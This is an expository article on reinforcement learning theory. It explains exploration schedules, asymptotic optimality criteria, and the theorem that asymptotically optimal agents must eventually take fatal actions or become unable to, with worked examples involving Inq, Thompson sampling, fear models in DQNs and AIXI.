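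Q-learning leaves the agent otherwise free to choose its actions, so even one that acts at random forever ends up with a correct table. To end up acting well too, it has to phase out its exploration. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) call a way of choosing actions "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if the agent takes each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit always takes the action with the highest estimated value. They assume a communicating MDP, because the agent typically has to revisit every state many times.

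That assumption fails in the three-action example. Action 0 removes the agent from the starting state for good, so the agent can take it there at most once. No way of choosing actions can satisfy Q-learning's condition in a single life.

The GLIE conditions apply only to states that the agent visits infinitely often. An agent that never takes action 0 violates them, because it stays in the starting state forever without trying every action there. Once an agent takes action 0, it never returns to the starting state, so the conditions only require it to try every action inside the trap. Every GLIE policy therefore takes action 0 with probability 1. The agent learns little from this, since it updates its estimate of action 0 only once. Episodic resets remove this difficulty by returning the agent to the starting state, where it can take action 0 as often as the theorem requires.

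### How quickly exploration can fade

The simplest method, random exploration with probability $\varepsilon$, is called $\varepsilon$-greedy. Singh and colleagues show that it is GLIE if $\varepsilon=c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, for any $c$ between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions, each action has a probability of at least $c/(mn)$. These probabilities sum to infinity, so by the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma the agent takes each action infinitely often. An action that can happen only once is certain to happen, because of the same infinite sum.

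Consider a favourable case, in which the agent already knows that action 2 is best and takes action 0 only when it explores. If it explores at rate $1/t$ over the three actions, its hazard is $1/(3t)$, and its chance of surviving $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{3t}\right)\approx 0.74\,T^{-1/3}.$$

The probability that the agent has never picked action 0 is 7.4% after a thousand steps and 0.7% after a million. The agent explores about 14 times in those million steps, and each time it has a one in three chance of picking action 0.

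A smaller $c$ reduces the risk but also makes exploration rarer. With $c=0.01$, the agent has a 95% chance of surviving a million steps, and the risk does not reach 50% until about $10^{90}$ steps. However, the expected number of explorations in the first million steps is only 0.14, so the agent most likely does not explore at all in that time. It is still guaranteed to learn everything eventually, but that guarantee is almost useless over any run that a designer could care about.

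If the exploration rate falls faster, as $1/t^2$, the agent has a 54% chance of never taking action 0. On average, it takes fewer than two random steps in an endless run, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Softmax exploration (also called Boltzmann exploration) can do somewhat better, because it gives worse-looking actions lower probabilities. The probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta_t Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta_t Q(b)}},$$

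and the agent "cools", or becomes less random, as $\beta_t$ rises. Suppose that the estimates have settled, and that the forbidden action's estimate is lower than the best one by a gap $\Delta$. Dividing the two probabilities gives

$$\frac{P(\text{forbidden})}{P(\text{best})}=e^{-\beta_t\Delta},\qquad\text{which equals } t^{-c}\text{ if }\ \beta_t=\frac{c\ln t}{\Delta}.$$

With $m$ actions, the agent always chooses the best one with probability between $1/m$ and 1, so the hazard lies between $t^{-c}/m$ and $t^{-c}$. The sum of the hazard over all $t$ is finite exactly when $c > 1$. If $c \le 1$, the agent is certain to take the forbidden action eventually.

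The GLIE schedule that Singh and colleagues derive is just on the wrong side of this line. It sets $\beta$ to $\ln n$ divided by the gap between the best and worst estimates. The action with the worst estimate then has $c=1$, and every other action has a smaller $c$.

A designer who gives up the GLIE guarantee can use softmax to make the agent stop trying terrible actions while it continues to try mediocre ones. If $\beta_t=k\ln t$, the agent stops trying any action whose gap is above $1/k$ after finitely many tries. With $\gamma=0.99$ and values on the 0 to 1 scale, the gap is 1 for action 0 and 0.01 for action 1. With $k=2$, the agent takes action 1 infinitely often if it stays out of the trap, and it has about a 49% chance of never taking action 0. About two thirds of the risk of taking action 0 comes from the first step, when $\ln t$ is 0 and the agent chooses at random. This approach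 requires the agent's value estimates to be right before it has ever tried action 0. If the agent wrongly estimates that a good action is terrible, the same rule makes it permanently stop trying that action.

An agent can also learn to avoid states where a random move would be harmful. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will always take the best action next, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a three-state MDP. In one of the states, an agent that never explores does best by going right (75.8 against 74.9 for going left), but one that explores half the time does best by going left (58.8 against 58.6), because going right leads to a state where a random move can be harmful. Learning to avoid such states lowers the hazard only if there are safer ones, and in the three-action example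 there are none, because action 0 is available at every step.

### Sublinear regret and optimism

Regret, the agent's shortfall against a reference policy, is sublinear if its average per step goes to zero. Several algorithms guarantee this in a communicating MDP. A wrong action there loses at most about as much reward as the agent could have earned in the time it takes to get back, and the diameter $D$ limits that time. The agent can therefore try everything and still have sublinear regret, as long as its experiments become rarer.

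A learning agent cannot avoid mistakes altogether. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on worst-case regret proportional to $\sqrt{DSAT}$, for diameter $D$, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps. With a diameter of 10, ten states and three actions, and leaving out the constant factor, this is about 17,000 after a million steps and 173,000 after a hundred million. The total keeps growing even though the regret per step falls from 0.017 to 0.0017.

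When there are traps, one wrong action can reduce the agent's reward for the rest of the run, and regret includes all of that lost reward. Regret is therefore a demanding criterion in multichain MDPs, where standard algorithms with sublinear regret in communicating MDPs can do very badly.

Many of these algorithms rely on optimism. The agent considers all the models that fit its data, picks the one in which it could earn the most, and follows the best policy for that model. In a communicating MDP, it then either earns the reward predicted by the model or collects data that rule the model out. But suppose action 2 pays 0.9 and the agent knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Until it tries action 0, its data fit a model in which action 0 pays 1 forever. That is more than 0.9, so the agent takes action 0.

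If this agent knows that the environment is deterministic, it takes action 0 within its first three steps. The hazard reaches 1 on one of those steps, so the result doesn't depend on small probabilities adding up. An optimistic agent avoids action 0 only if it first finds an action whose reward no other action could exceed. For example, if action 2 gives the maximum reward of 1 and the agent happens to try it first, it has no reason to try anything else.

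### Judging the agent from where it now stands

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a different kind of criterion, one that depends only on the agent's future. Let $V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and let $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the best value that any policy could still achieve after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

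$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

with probability 1 if the policy or the environment is random. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall goes to zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

A weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero. For example, it could explore in bursts, with a burst of $k$ steps starting at step $2^k$ for each $k$. By about step one million it would have spent only 210 steps exploring, but its value would drop during every burst, so it would not be strongly optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a criterion in which the expected shortfall goes to zero.

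All of these definitions measure an agent's shortfall against the best value still achievable, so an agent in a trap can satisfy them. If the agent takes action 0 on its first step, its value and the best value still achievable are both 0 from then on. Its shortfall therefore stays at 0, and in this environment it meets the strong criterion from its second step. An agent that idles forever with action 1 has a shortfall of 1 at every step and fails even the weak criterion, although it could start earning reward at any time.

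Lattimore and Hutter point out that their definitions count an agent as optimal even if it deliberately enters a "hell" from which it cannot escape. They say the problem seems unavoidable when environments contain traps, and that it also affects the popular probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees for finite MDPs. The definitions can be reasonably defended, because an agent that starts out ignorant cannot avoid every trap in every environment, so no agent could meet a criterion that penalised it in full for all of them. A designer can still ask the agent to make the best of its situation, but a designer who has forbidden an action cares how the agent got into that situation.

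### Why exploration can never end

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, if the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could simulate without randomness. The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always gives a reward of one half and down gives zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that is about to choose down 29 times in a row has a value below three eighths, while the best achievable value is one half. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, there is therefore some step $N$ after which it never begins such a run again.

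Now suppose the environment changes after step $N$, so that the 29th consecutive down and every later down pay 1. The agent never chooses down 29 times in a row, so it sees and does the same things as before. Its value stays at one half or less, while a policy that always chooses down has a value of at least three quarters, so the shortfall is at least a quarter forever. To be strongly optimal in the original environment, the agent must stop exploring, and it therefore fails to be strongly optimal in the altered one.

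Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting. It keeps a list of possible environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, it has a $1/n$ probability of starting a burst of about $\ln n$ random actions. The bursts must keep getting longer because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of unpromising actions. In a three-action version, a burst that starts at step one million lasts about 14 steps and has a better than 99% chance of including action 0. The agent is certain to start infinitely many bursts, so it is certain to take action 0 eventually.

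Taking single random steps at rate $1/t$ is less dangerous, but the agent does not learn enough from them. Cohen and colleagues point out that an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with $\varepsilon=1/t$ can miss a feature of the environment that appears only at exponentially spaced times. If the feature appears only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent explores at those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These probabilities sum to 1, so the agent explores only finitely often when the feature is present, and may never do so. Exploration rates that decay more slowly can fail in the same way for rarer features.

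A Bayesian agent that simply maximises expected reward under its current beliefs also lacks the long-run guarantee. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes Laurent Orseau's proof that, in general environments, such an agent can settle on a strategy that seems good enough and stop exploring. There is then an environment in which its shortfall is exactly one half at every step after some point. The agent may still avoid a disaster by not exploring.

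### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

Three more recent agents add exploration to Bayesian beliefs. All three start with a prior over possible environments and update it as they go.

The Thompson sampling agent draws a random environment from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of a countable class, though the shortfall itself need not go to zero with probability 1. They also prove that its regret is sublinear if the environment is recoverable, meaning roughly that no past behaviour permanently worsens the agent's prospects.

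Suppose the agent faces the three-action example with unknown labels, and its prior gives equal weight to the six possible environments. It tries the label that is best in the environment it has drawn. If this label is action 2, the agent sees a reward of 1 and never tries anything else. If it is action 0, the agent is trapped. If it is action 1, the agent gets no reward and eventually tries another label, which traps it with probability $\frac12$. The probability that the agent is ever trapped is therefore $\frac13+\frac13\cdot\frac12=\frac12$.

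That is a serious risk but not a certainty, because with only six possible environments the agent soon has nothing useful left to learn. In the class of all computable environments, there is always more to learn, because for every step $k$ the class includes an environment in which a previously useless action starts to yield reward at step $k$.

BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, but it also calculates how much it could expect to learn by exploring. It measures learning by information gain, which is large when new observations would change its beliefs a great deal. When the expected gain exceeds a threshold, the agent spends a whole effective horizon on the actions it expects to learn most from, regardless of reward. *AIXIjs* (2017) states the theorem that BayesExp is asymptotically optimal if this threshold falls to zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues specify that the optimality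 is weak. While exploring, the agent can still choose an untried action that it expects to be bad, because it might learn from the result.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed it to consider "expeditions", which are plans to explore for $m$ steps. At each step, it follows the most informative $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability

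$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. There are $m$ possible starting points for each length, so the caps add up to 1 over all lengths. If it is not exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The agent decides at every step whether to continue an expedition, rather than committing to the whole of it at the start. At the cap, it follows a given three-step expedition with probability 1/36 per step, so it has at least a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing one that it could start now. For a five-step expedition, the chance is about 1 in 76 billion. This is extremely slow, but it is enough in an endless run.

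The proof that Inq works relies on the agent having only a finite amount to learn. If some expedition stayed informative forever, the agent would keep completing it, and the total information gained would be infinite. So the expected information gain from every expedition goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. As they shrink, the agent becomes able to predict the results of any course of action over its horizon, including those it rarely takes.

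This is consistent with the theorem that no strongly optimal policy exists, because Lattimore and Hutter defined a policy as a function that returns one definite action for each history, so their theorem covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic policy has a definite last step at which it explores for long enough, and the altered environment can be built around that step. Inq has no such step, because its choices are random and its exploration can become ever rarer without ending.

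Randomness would not be enough if Inq committed to long expeditions, because its value would drop at the start of each one, infinitely often. Inq decides again at every step whether to keep exploring, so even in the middle of an expedition it will probably return to collecting reward on the next step, and its value stays close to the best achievable.

Inq's guarantee requires a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. No computer program can run the full agent, since no computable policy is strongly optimal in this class. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation in simulated grids where one cell dispensed rewards. It performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on a 10 by 10 grid, and better than Thompson sampling on a 20 by 20 grid. The tests measured how quickly the agents found reward but did not measure how well they avoided traps.

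Exploration can still be fatal even if its probability falls to zero. For $m$-step expeditions, the proof shows only that the $(m+1)$th powers of the exploration probabilities have a finite sum. For one-step expeditions, these powers are squares, so probabilities that fall like $1/t$ meet the condition because $1/t^2$ has a finite sum, even though the probabilities themselves sum to infinity. A 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that, under an assumption about the environment, asymptotically optimal agents must try everything infinitely often.

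### Networks that forget their disasters

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent that has learned to avoid something keeps avoiding it unless it chooses to explore. This is true of an agent that stores its estimates in a table, because its estimate for a dangerous action stays the same even if it does not take that action for a million steps. An agent that uses a neural network can forget what it has learned, so the danger may persist even if the agent explores less and less.

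Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which replace the table of Q-learning with a neural network. A DQN typically trains on a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding disasters, fewer remain in the store, until the network trains on almost none. Its estimates for the dangerous states then drift, and the agent goes back to them. A larger penalty does not help, because it disappears from the store with the disaster. Even if the store holds all past experience, disasters become a tiny fraction of it.

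Adventure Seeker is a simple game designed to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the player's position, but a player who goes past either end falls off. A good policy is to climb to a certain point and then turn back. The DQN learned to do this quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and fell off. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's rate of catastrophes per turn levelled off above zero.

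Their remedy was to train a second network, the "fear model", to predict the probability that a state would lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. They kept separate stores of dangerous and safe states for this network, drew half of its training examples from each, and never discarded the dangerous ones. The agent subtracted $\lambda$ times the predicted probability from the value it was learning. If the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the fear model is accurate, this penalty lowers the agent's average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$.

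In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the agents with a fear model also did far better than the plain DQN, but the warning had to come early enough. With a warning distance of five steps, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing, because the pole could no longer be saved five steps before it fell. The researchers then increased the distance to 20 steps. Simply showing the DQN more of its past catastrophes did not help.

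Results were more mixed on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The agents with a fear model earned more reward in all three. They also had fewer catastrophes in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they lost lives about as often as the plain DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have been trading lives for points.

The fear model addressed forgetting, not exploration. The agents still took random actions with some probability, and they stayed safe by keeping far enough from the edge that one random move did no harm. The fear model also had to learn from real catastrophes, which the agents could supply only because each game restarted afterwards.

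## The proof that asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated

An exploration rate like $1/t$ makes a forbidden action certain eventually because the exploration probabilities sum to infinity. Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result that does not depend on how the agent explores. Suppose an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and its true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. Then the agent will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* had already stated informally in 2016, in wording suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent that avoids every trap cannot be asymptotically optimal.

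### Contexts and opportunities

The theorem needs a precise notion of an opportunity. A context is a set of finite histories, such as "the last reward was 0" or "the agent has not yet taken action 0". A context occurs at step $t$ if the history so far belongs to it, and it is decidable if a computer program can determine whether any given finite history belongs to it. As before, an event is a set of infinite histories. A finite history $h$ settles the event $E$, written $h\in E$, if every possible continuation of $h$ belongs to $E$.

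An event $E$ is accessible infinitely often in the true environment $\mu$ if there are a computable deterministic policy $\pi^E$, a decidable context $\tau$, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$ that meet two conditions. The context $\tau$ occurs infinitely often, and whenever it occurs,

$$P^{\pi^E}_\mu\left(h_{<t+k}\in E\mid h_{<t}\right)>\varepsilon .$$

The agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities, and each time the same recipe has at least a fixed chance of bringing about the event. If no such recipe and context exist, the event "becomes inaccessible". In the three-action example, the recipe is to take action 0, the context is "not yet taken", $k$ is 1 and the recipe always works.

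Some events are inaccessible from the start under this definition. One example is "the agent takes action 1 only finitely often". No finite history can determine whether this event occurs, so no $k$-step strategy can bring it about, and the theorem is trivially true of it.

The assumption about the true environment has the name No Heaven:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_\mu(h_{<t})<1\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

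A value of 1 means maximal reward at every future step. Under the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value eventually stays below 1 by some margin. The three-action example breaks this assumption because action 2 gives a reward of 1 every time. From here on, action 2 gives a reward of 0.9 instead.

### Why the agent must try everything

The theorem rests on a lemma called "Try Everything", which applies to any computable deterministic policy $\pi$, any decidable context $C$ and any number of steps $m$. If $C$ occurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow $\pi$ for $m$ consecutive steps starting from $C$. Following $\pi$ means choosing the actions that $\pi$ would have chosen, for whatever reason.

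Start with $m=1$ and suppose that the lemma is false.

1. With positive probability, $C$ then occurs infinitely often but the agent follows $\pi$ there only finitely many times. So there is some number $n$ such that, with positive probability, it does so exactly $n$ times and never again.
2. Build a new environment $\nu$. It copies $\mu$ until the agent follows $\pi$ from $C$ for the $(n+1)$th time, and from then on it pays a reward of 1 at every step. A program can simulate $\nu$, because it only has to simulate $\mu$, recognise $C$, compute $\pi$ and keep count. The agent's guarantee therefore covers $\nu$.
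3. In the runs where the agent stops after $n$ tries, $\nu$ and $\mu$ produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities. The agent's policy depends only on the history, so it behaves the same way in both. These runs have the same positive probability in $\nu$ as in $\mu$.
4. Whenever $C$ occurs later in such a run, the best attainable value in $\nu$ is 1, because one more try would start the maximal rewards. But the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin, thanks to No Heaven.
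5. Since $C$ occurs infinitely often, this shortfall keeps coming back. The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal in $\nu$, which contradicts the guarantee.

The published proof passes over a subtlety in the fourth step. No Heaven limits the agent's value in $\mu$, but the shortfall is measured in $\nu$, where the agent's value is higher if it might still make the extra try. A theorem of Paul Lévy's resolves this by showing that, with probability 1, if something never happens in a run, its probability given the history so far goes to 0. The difference between the agent's values in $\mu$ and $\nu$ therefore goes to 0 in the runs that matter.

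The argument holds even though $\nu$ is far-fetched. However many times the agent has tried something with bad results, some computable environment is consistent with all of that experience and gives maximal reward from the next try onwards.

Recipes with several steps need another argument, because a distant heaven may not be worth pursuing. With $\gamma=0.99$, a plan that gives no reward for 99 steps and then 1 forever has a value of only 0.37. An agent that already receives 0.9 per step loses nothing by ignoring it. The proof goes by induction. Suppose that the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps of the recipe infinitely often, but completes all $m$ only $n$ times. Let $\nu$ give maximal reward from the $(n+1)$th completion onward. After the $n$th completion, every time the agent gets through $m-1$ steps, it is one step from heaven in $\nu$. The best attainable value is then 1 again,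 and if the agent turns back, it falls short of that value in the same way as before. So the agent must complete all $m$ steps infinitely often too.

A short horizon therefore does not protect the agent. Even at $\gamma=0.99$, the agent eventually carries out every computable 1,000-step plan from every decidable context that keeps recurring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* showed that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for a full effective horizon infinitely often. Under the No Heaven assumption, it must also explore for any finite number of steps infinitely often.

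### From repeated chances to certainty

For a forbidden action, the theorem follows quickly from the lemma. Suppose the agent has a positive probability of never taking action 0. In the runs where it never does, the context "action 0 not yet taken" occurs at every step, so by the lemma the agent takes action 0 infinitely often, which is a contradiction. Its lifetime risk is therefore 1. An agent that keeps to a risk budget, however it spreads that budget, cannot be asymptotically optimal in this class of environments.

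For a general event, suppose that $E$ is accessible infinitely often. By the lemma, the agent completes the recipe $\pi^E$ infinitely often from the context $\tau$. If each completion that does not overlap an earlier one has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing $E$, the probability that $E$ has not happened after $j$ of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^j\to 0 .$$

So either $E$ happens, or it was not accessible infinitely often after all.

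This calculation is incomplete for recipes with more than one step, because the published inequality does not account for the agent reacting to what it sees partway through. Suppose a machine explodes half the time when the agent presses a button twice, and a red light after the first press shows when a second press would cause an explosion. An agent that stops at every red light can still complete the recipe infinitely often, when the light stays off, without ever causing an explosion.

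The theorem still holds if one applies the lemma one step at a time. The agent makes the first button press infinitely often, so the red light comes on infinitely often. "The red light has just come on" is a decidable context, so by the lemma the agent presses again in that context. The same repair works for longer recipes if a program can recognise the event and estimate, from the history so far, how likely the rest of the recipe is to cause it.

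### Agents with weaker guarantees

Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall goes to zero, so an agent can afford to miss opportunities that become rare enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace "infinitely often" with "regularly". A context occurs regularly if the fraction of steps at which it occurs stays above some positive number in the long run:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[h_{<k}\in C\right]>0 ,$$

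where the bracket is 1 if $C$ occurs at step $k$ and 0 otherwise. Their second theorem is that, for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent and under No Heaven, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. An opportunity that comes up only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on falls under the theorem for strong agents but not under this one.

The proof uses the same environment $\nu$. If the agent neglects a one-step recipe in a context that occurs regularly, it has a shortfall on a fixed share of all steps, so its average shortfall cannot go to zero. But the induction to longer recipes fails. The one-step case shows only that the agent begins the recipe infinitely often, which need not be regularly. An agent that always turned back just before the end might be in that position so rarely that its average shortfall still went to zero. The published appendix shows only that such contexts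 do not recur regularly, so its conclusion that they occur finitely often does not follow.

The proof does not need the induction for some longer recipes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an ordinary reward of 0.9, a heaven that is ten unrewarded steps away is worth 0.904, so an agent that never pursues it falls short of the optimal value every time the context occurs. At eleven steps the value drops to 0.895, which is less than 0.9, so this argument fails too.

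The gap does not help an agent that faces a single forbidden action. The context "not yet taken" is as regular as possible, since it occurs at every step until the agent takes the action, so BayesExp also has a lifetime risk of 1. Thompson sampling does too, because its expected shortfall goes to zero, whereas a probability $p > 0$ of never taking action 0 would keep its expected shortfall in $\nu$ at about $0.1p$ or more.

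Settling for nearly optimal behaviour does not help either. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. In the long run, its value stays within a chosen tolerance of the best attainable. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the agent can never get more than 0.9, the shortfall of at least 0.1 in $\nu$ still exceeds the tolerance, so the proof of the lemma applies unchanged. The lemma is not needed for this agent, however, because it explores at random at a constant rate forever. With a tolerance of 0.05 and $\gamma=0.99$, the paper's theorem allows a rate of up to 1 in 20,000. At this maximum rate, with three actions, the probability that the agent has taken action 0 reaches 50% within about 42,000 steps.

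### How much the theorem assumes

For a single forbidden action, the proof needs a class of only two environments, not the class of all computable environments. In both, action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 0.9. Action 0 leads to a reward of 0 forever in the first environment and a reward of 1 forever in the second. An agent that never takes action 0 falls short of the optimal reward by at least 0.1 forever in the second environment. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart until it takes action 0, so if it is asymptotically optimal in both, it is certain to take action 0 in both.

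The policy that takes action 0 on the first step meets the strong criterion in both environments without learning anything. The problem therefore comes less from the size of the class than from the criterion, which an agent can meet after falling into the trap but not if it misses heaven. A designer can avoid the problem by ruling out the second environment, but this requires knowing in advance that action 0 does not lead to heaven. This is easy for an action the designer has already identified as fatal, and the designer can simply remove it from the agent's options. It is much harder for fatal actions that nobody has thought of.

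The theorem also requires that the opportunities keep coming. It does not cover a danger that the agent meets only once, such as a bridge it crosses once. It also does not cover a danger that shrinks with each attempt, such as a stunt whose $j$th attempt is fatal with probability $1/(j+1)^2$. No fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ is a lower bound on the risk of every attempt, and the lifetime risk is only one half. Some program must also be able to recognise the opportunities, so a danger that strikes only at moments no program can pick out does not count as accessible.

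The No Heaven assumption is mild because it allows the agent to receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as these rewards do not fill its whole horizon. For example, if the agent gets 1 on 99 steps out of every 100 and 0 on the other, its value at $\gamma=0.99$ never rises above about 0.994. A designer could deliberately break the assumption by giving maximal reward forever and building an agent that recognises this and stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. They also note that the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time (Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling) try everything even when a heaven is available.

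The theorem does not specify when an agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. Asymptotic optimality is a property of the limit, so an agent could follow a safe routine for $10^{100}$ steps before it starts exploring and still be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues saw Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explore until they fell into traps in a small simulated grid, but that reflects how quickly those agents explore. The theorem also does not give a lifetime risk for agents without the guarantee, and nobody has shown that any system in practical use is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The lifetime risk of such a system could be anything from 0 to 1.

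### Is an agent that cannot destroy itself incapacitated?

Cohen and colleagues prove that destruction either happens or becomes inaccessible, and they interpret the second outcome as incapacitation. They concede that "incapacitated" would be an odd word for a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. They have in mind an advanced agent in the real world, like a person or an autopilot, which can normally destroy itself in many ways and could lose all of them only by losing many other abilities too. They compare this to psychiatric hospitals, where even a pen can be dangerous to a patient.

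The argument is plausible for an agent that can act freely, because it could use almost any power over the physical world to harm itself. But destruction can also become inaccessible for harmless reasons. An engineer might install a guard that blocks the fatal action, or the danger might keep receding, as with the stunt above. The agent could then go on doing useful work indefinitely.

The agent could even make itself safe. The three-action example can be given a fourth action that leads permanently to a room where every action gives a reward of 0.9 and nothing can go wrong. By the lemma, an asymptotically optimal agent is certain to eventually take either action 0 or the new action, and whichever it takes first puts the other out of reach. If the two are equally likely to come first, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up in the safe room, receiving as much reward as it ever could outside.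 Calling that agent incapacitated would be strange. When a permanently safe state is as easy to reach as destruction, the theorem does not determine which one the agent reaches.

The theorem also covers good events, so an asymptotically optimal agent will bring about every good event that stays accessible. Destruction is special because it prevents everything that would have come later.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

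An agent can escape the theorem by exploring less. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions, here called "stay" and "try". Staying always pays 0.5. Trying pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards, or else it never pays. The agent puts a probability of 1/2 on "never" and a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

on each starting step $i=0,1,2,\ldots$, and it discounts with $\gamma=0.9$. For $i=0$ the probability is 1/4.

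If the agent always stays, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries once at step 0, keeps trying if it gets a reward of 1, and otherwise stays forever. With probability 1/4 the try pays off and the value is 1. With probability 3/4 the agent loses one step's reward and then earns 0.5 per step, which has a value of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. Its expected value is

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.45=0.5875 .$$

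This beats 0.5, so the best Bayesian policy includes some exploration at the start.

Now suppose that the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Even if trying again would pay 1 forever in all the remaining cases, the expected value of another try is at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times0.45+\frac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455 ,$$

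which is less than 0.5. Staying does not give the agent any new evidence about trying, so the same bound holds at every later step, and the agent never tries again.

Step 100 is later than necessary. The same calculation shows that one failed try at step 9 or later permanently stops the agent from trying, so it makes at most ten failed tries in an endless run. If trying starts to work at step 1,000, the agent never finds out. It receives 0.5 per step forever instead of the 1 it could have had, though it was right to take that risk given its beliefs.

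### How AIXI escapes, and what it gives up

AIXI does the same with all computable environments in place of this short list. Lattimore and Hutter recount that Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, until Orseau proved that it was not.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents Orseau's argument using an environment where a familiar action gives a reward of one half and each exploration forfeits a whole effective horizon of reward. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the reward its own behaviour will bring becomes accurate over time. If the agent explored infinitely often, it would eventually expect almost no reward at the start of each exploration. But it always gives the true environment at least its initial probability $w$. Since the familiar action gives one half in that environment, the agent expects at least $w/2$ from staying with it. An agent that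 maximises expected reward cannot keep choosing almost nothing over $w/2$, so it eventually stops exploring.

The theorem on destruction therefore does not apply to AIXI. Cohen and colleagues think such an agent can reasonably decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this behaviour as an advantage over methods that reward novelty for its own sake, because AIXI explores only where it expects exploration to be useful.

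In exchange, AIXI loses the assurance that it will ever learn to act well. Its performance depends on its prior, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly it can do with a poor one. The paper's "dogmatic prior" starts from any computable policy $\pi$ and puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent follows $\pi$, it sees no evidence against this belief, so the belief never weakens. If the agent assigns this environment a probability of about 99%, it values deviating at no more than about 0.01, so it keeps following $\pi$ whenever it expects $\pi$ to earn more than that.

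For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior follows $\pi$ and earns about one third per step, although guessing at random would earn one half. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI never converges to optimal behaviour. Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but they did not find a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They note that the problem can disappear if mistakes are recoverable, since a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only ergodic MDPs is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit.

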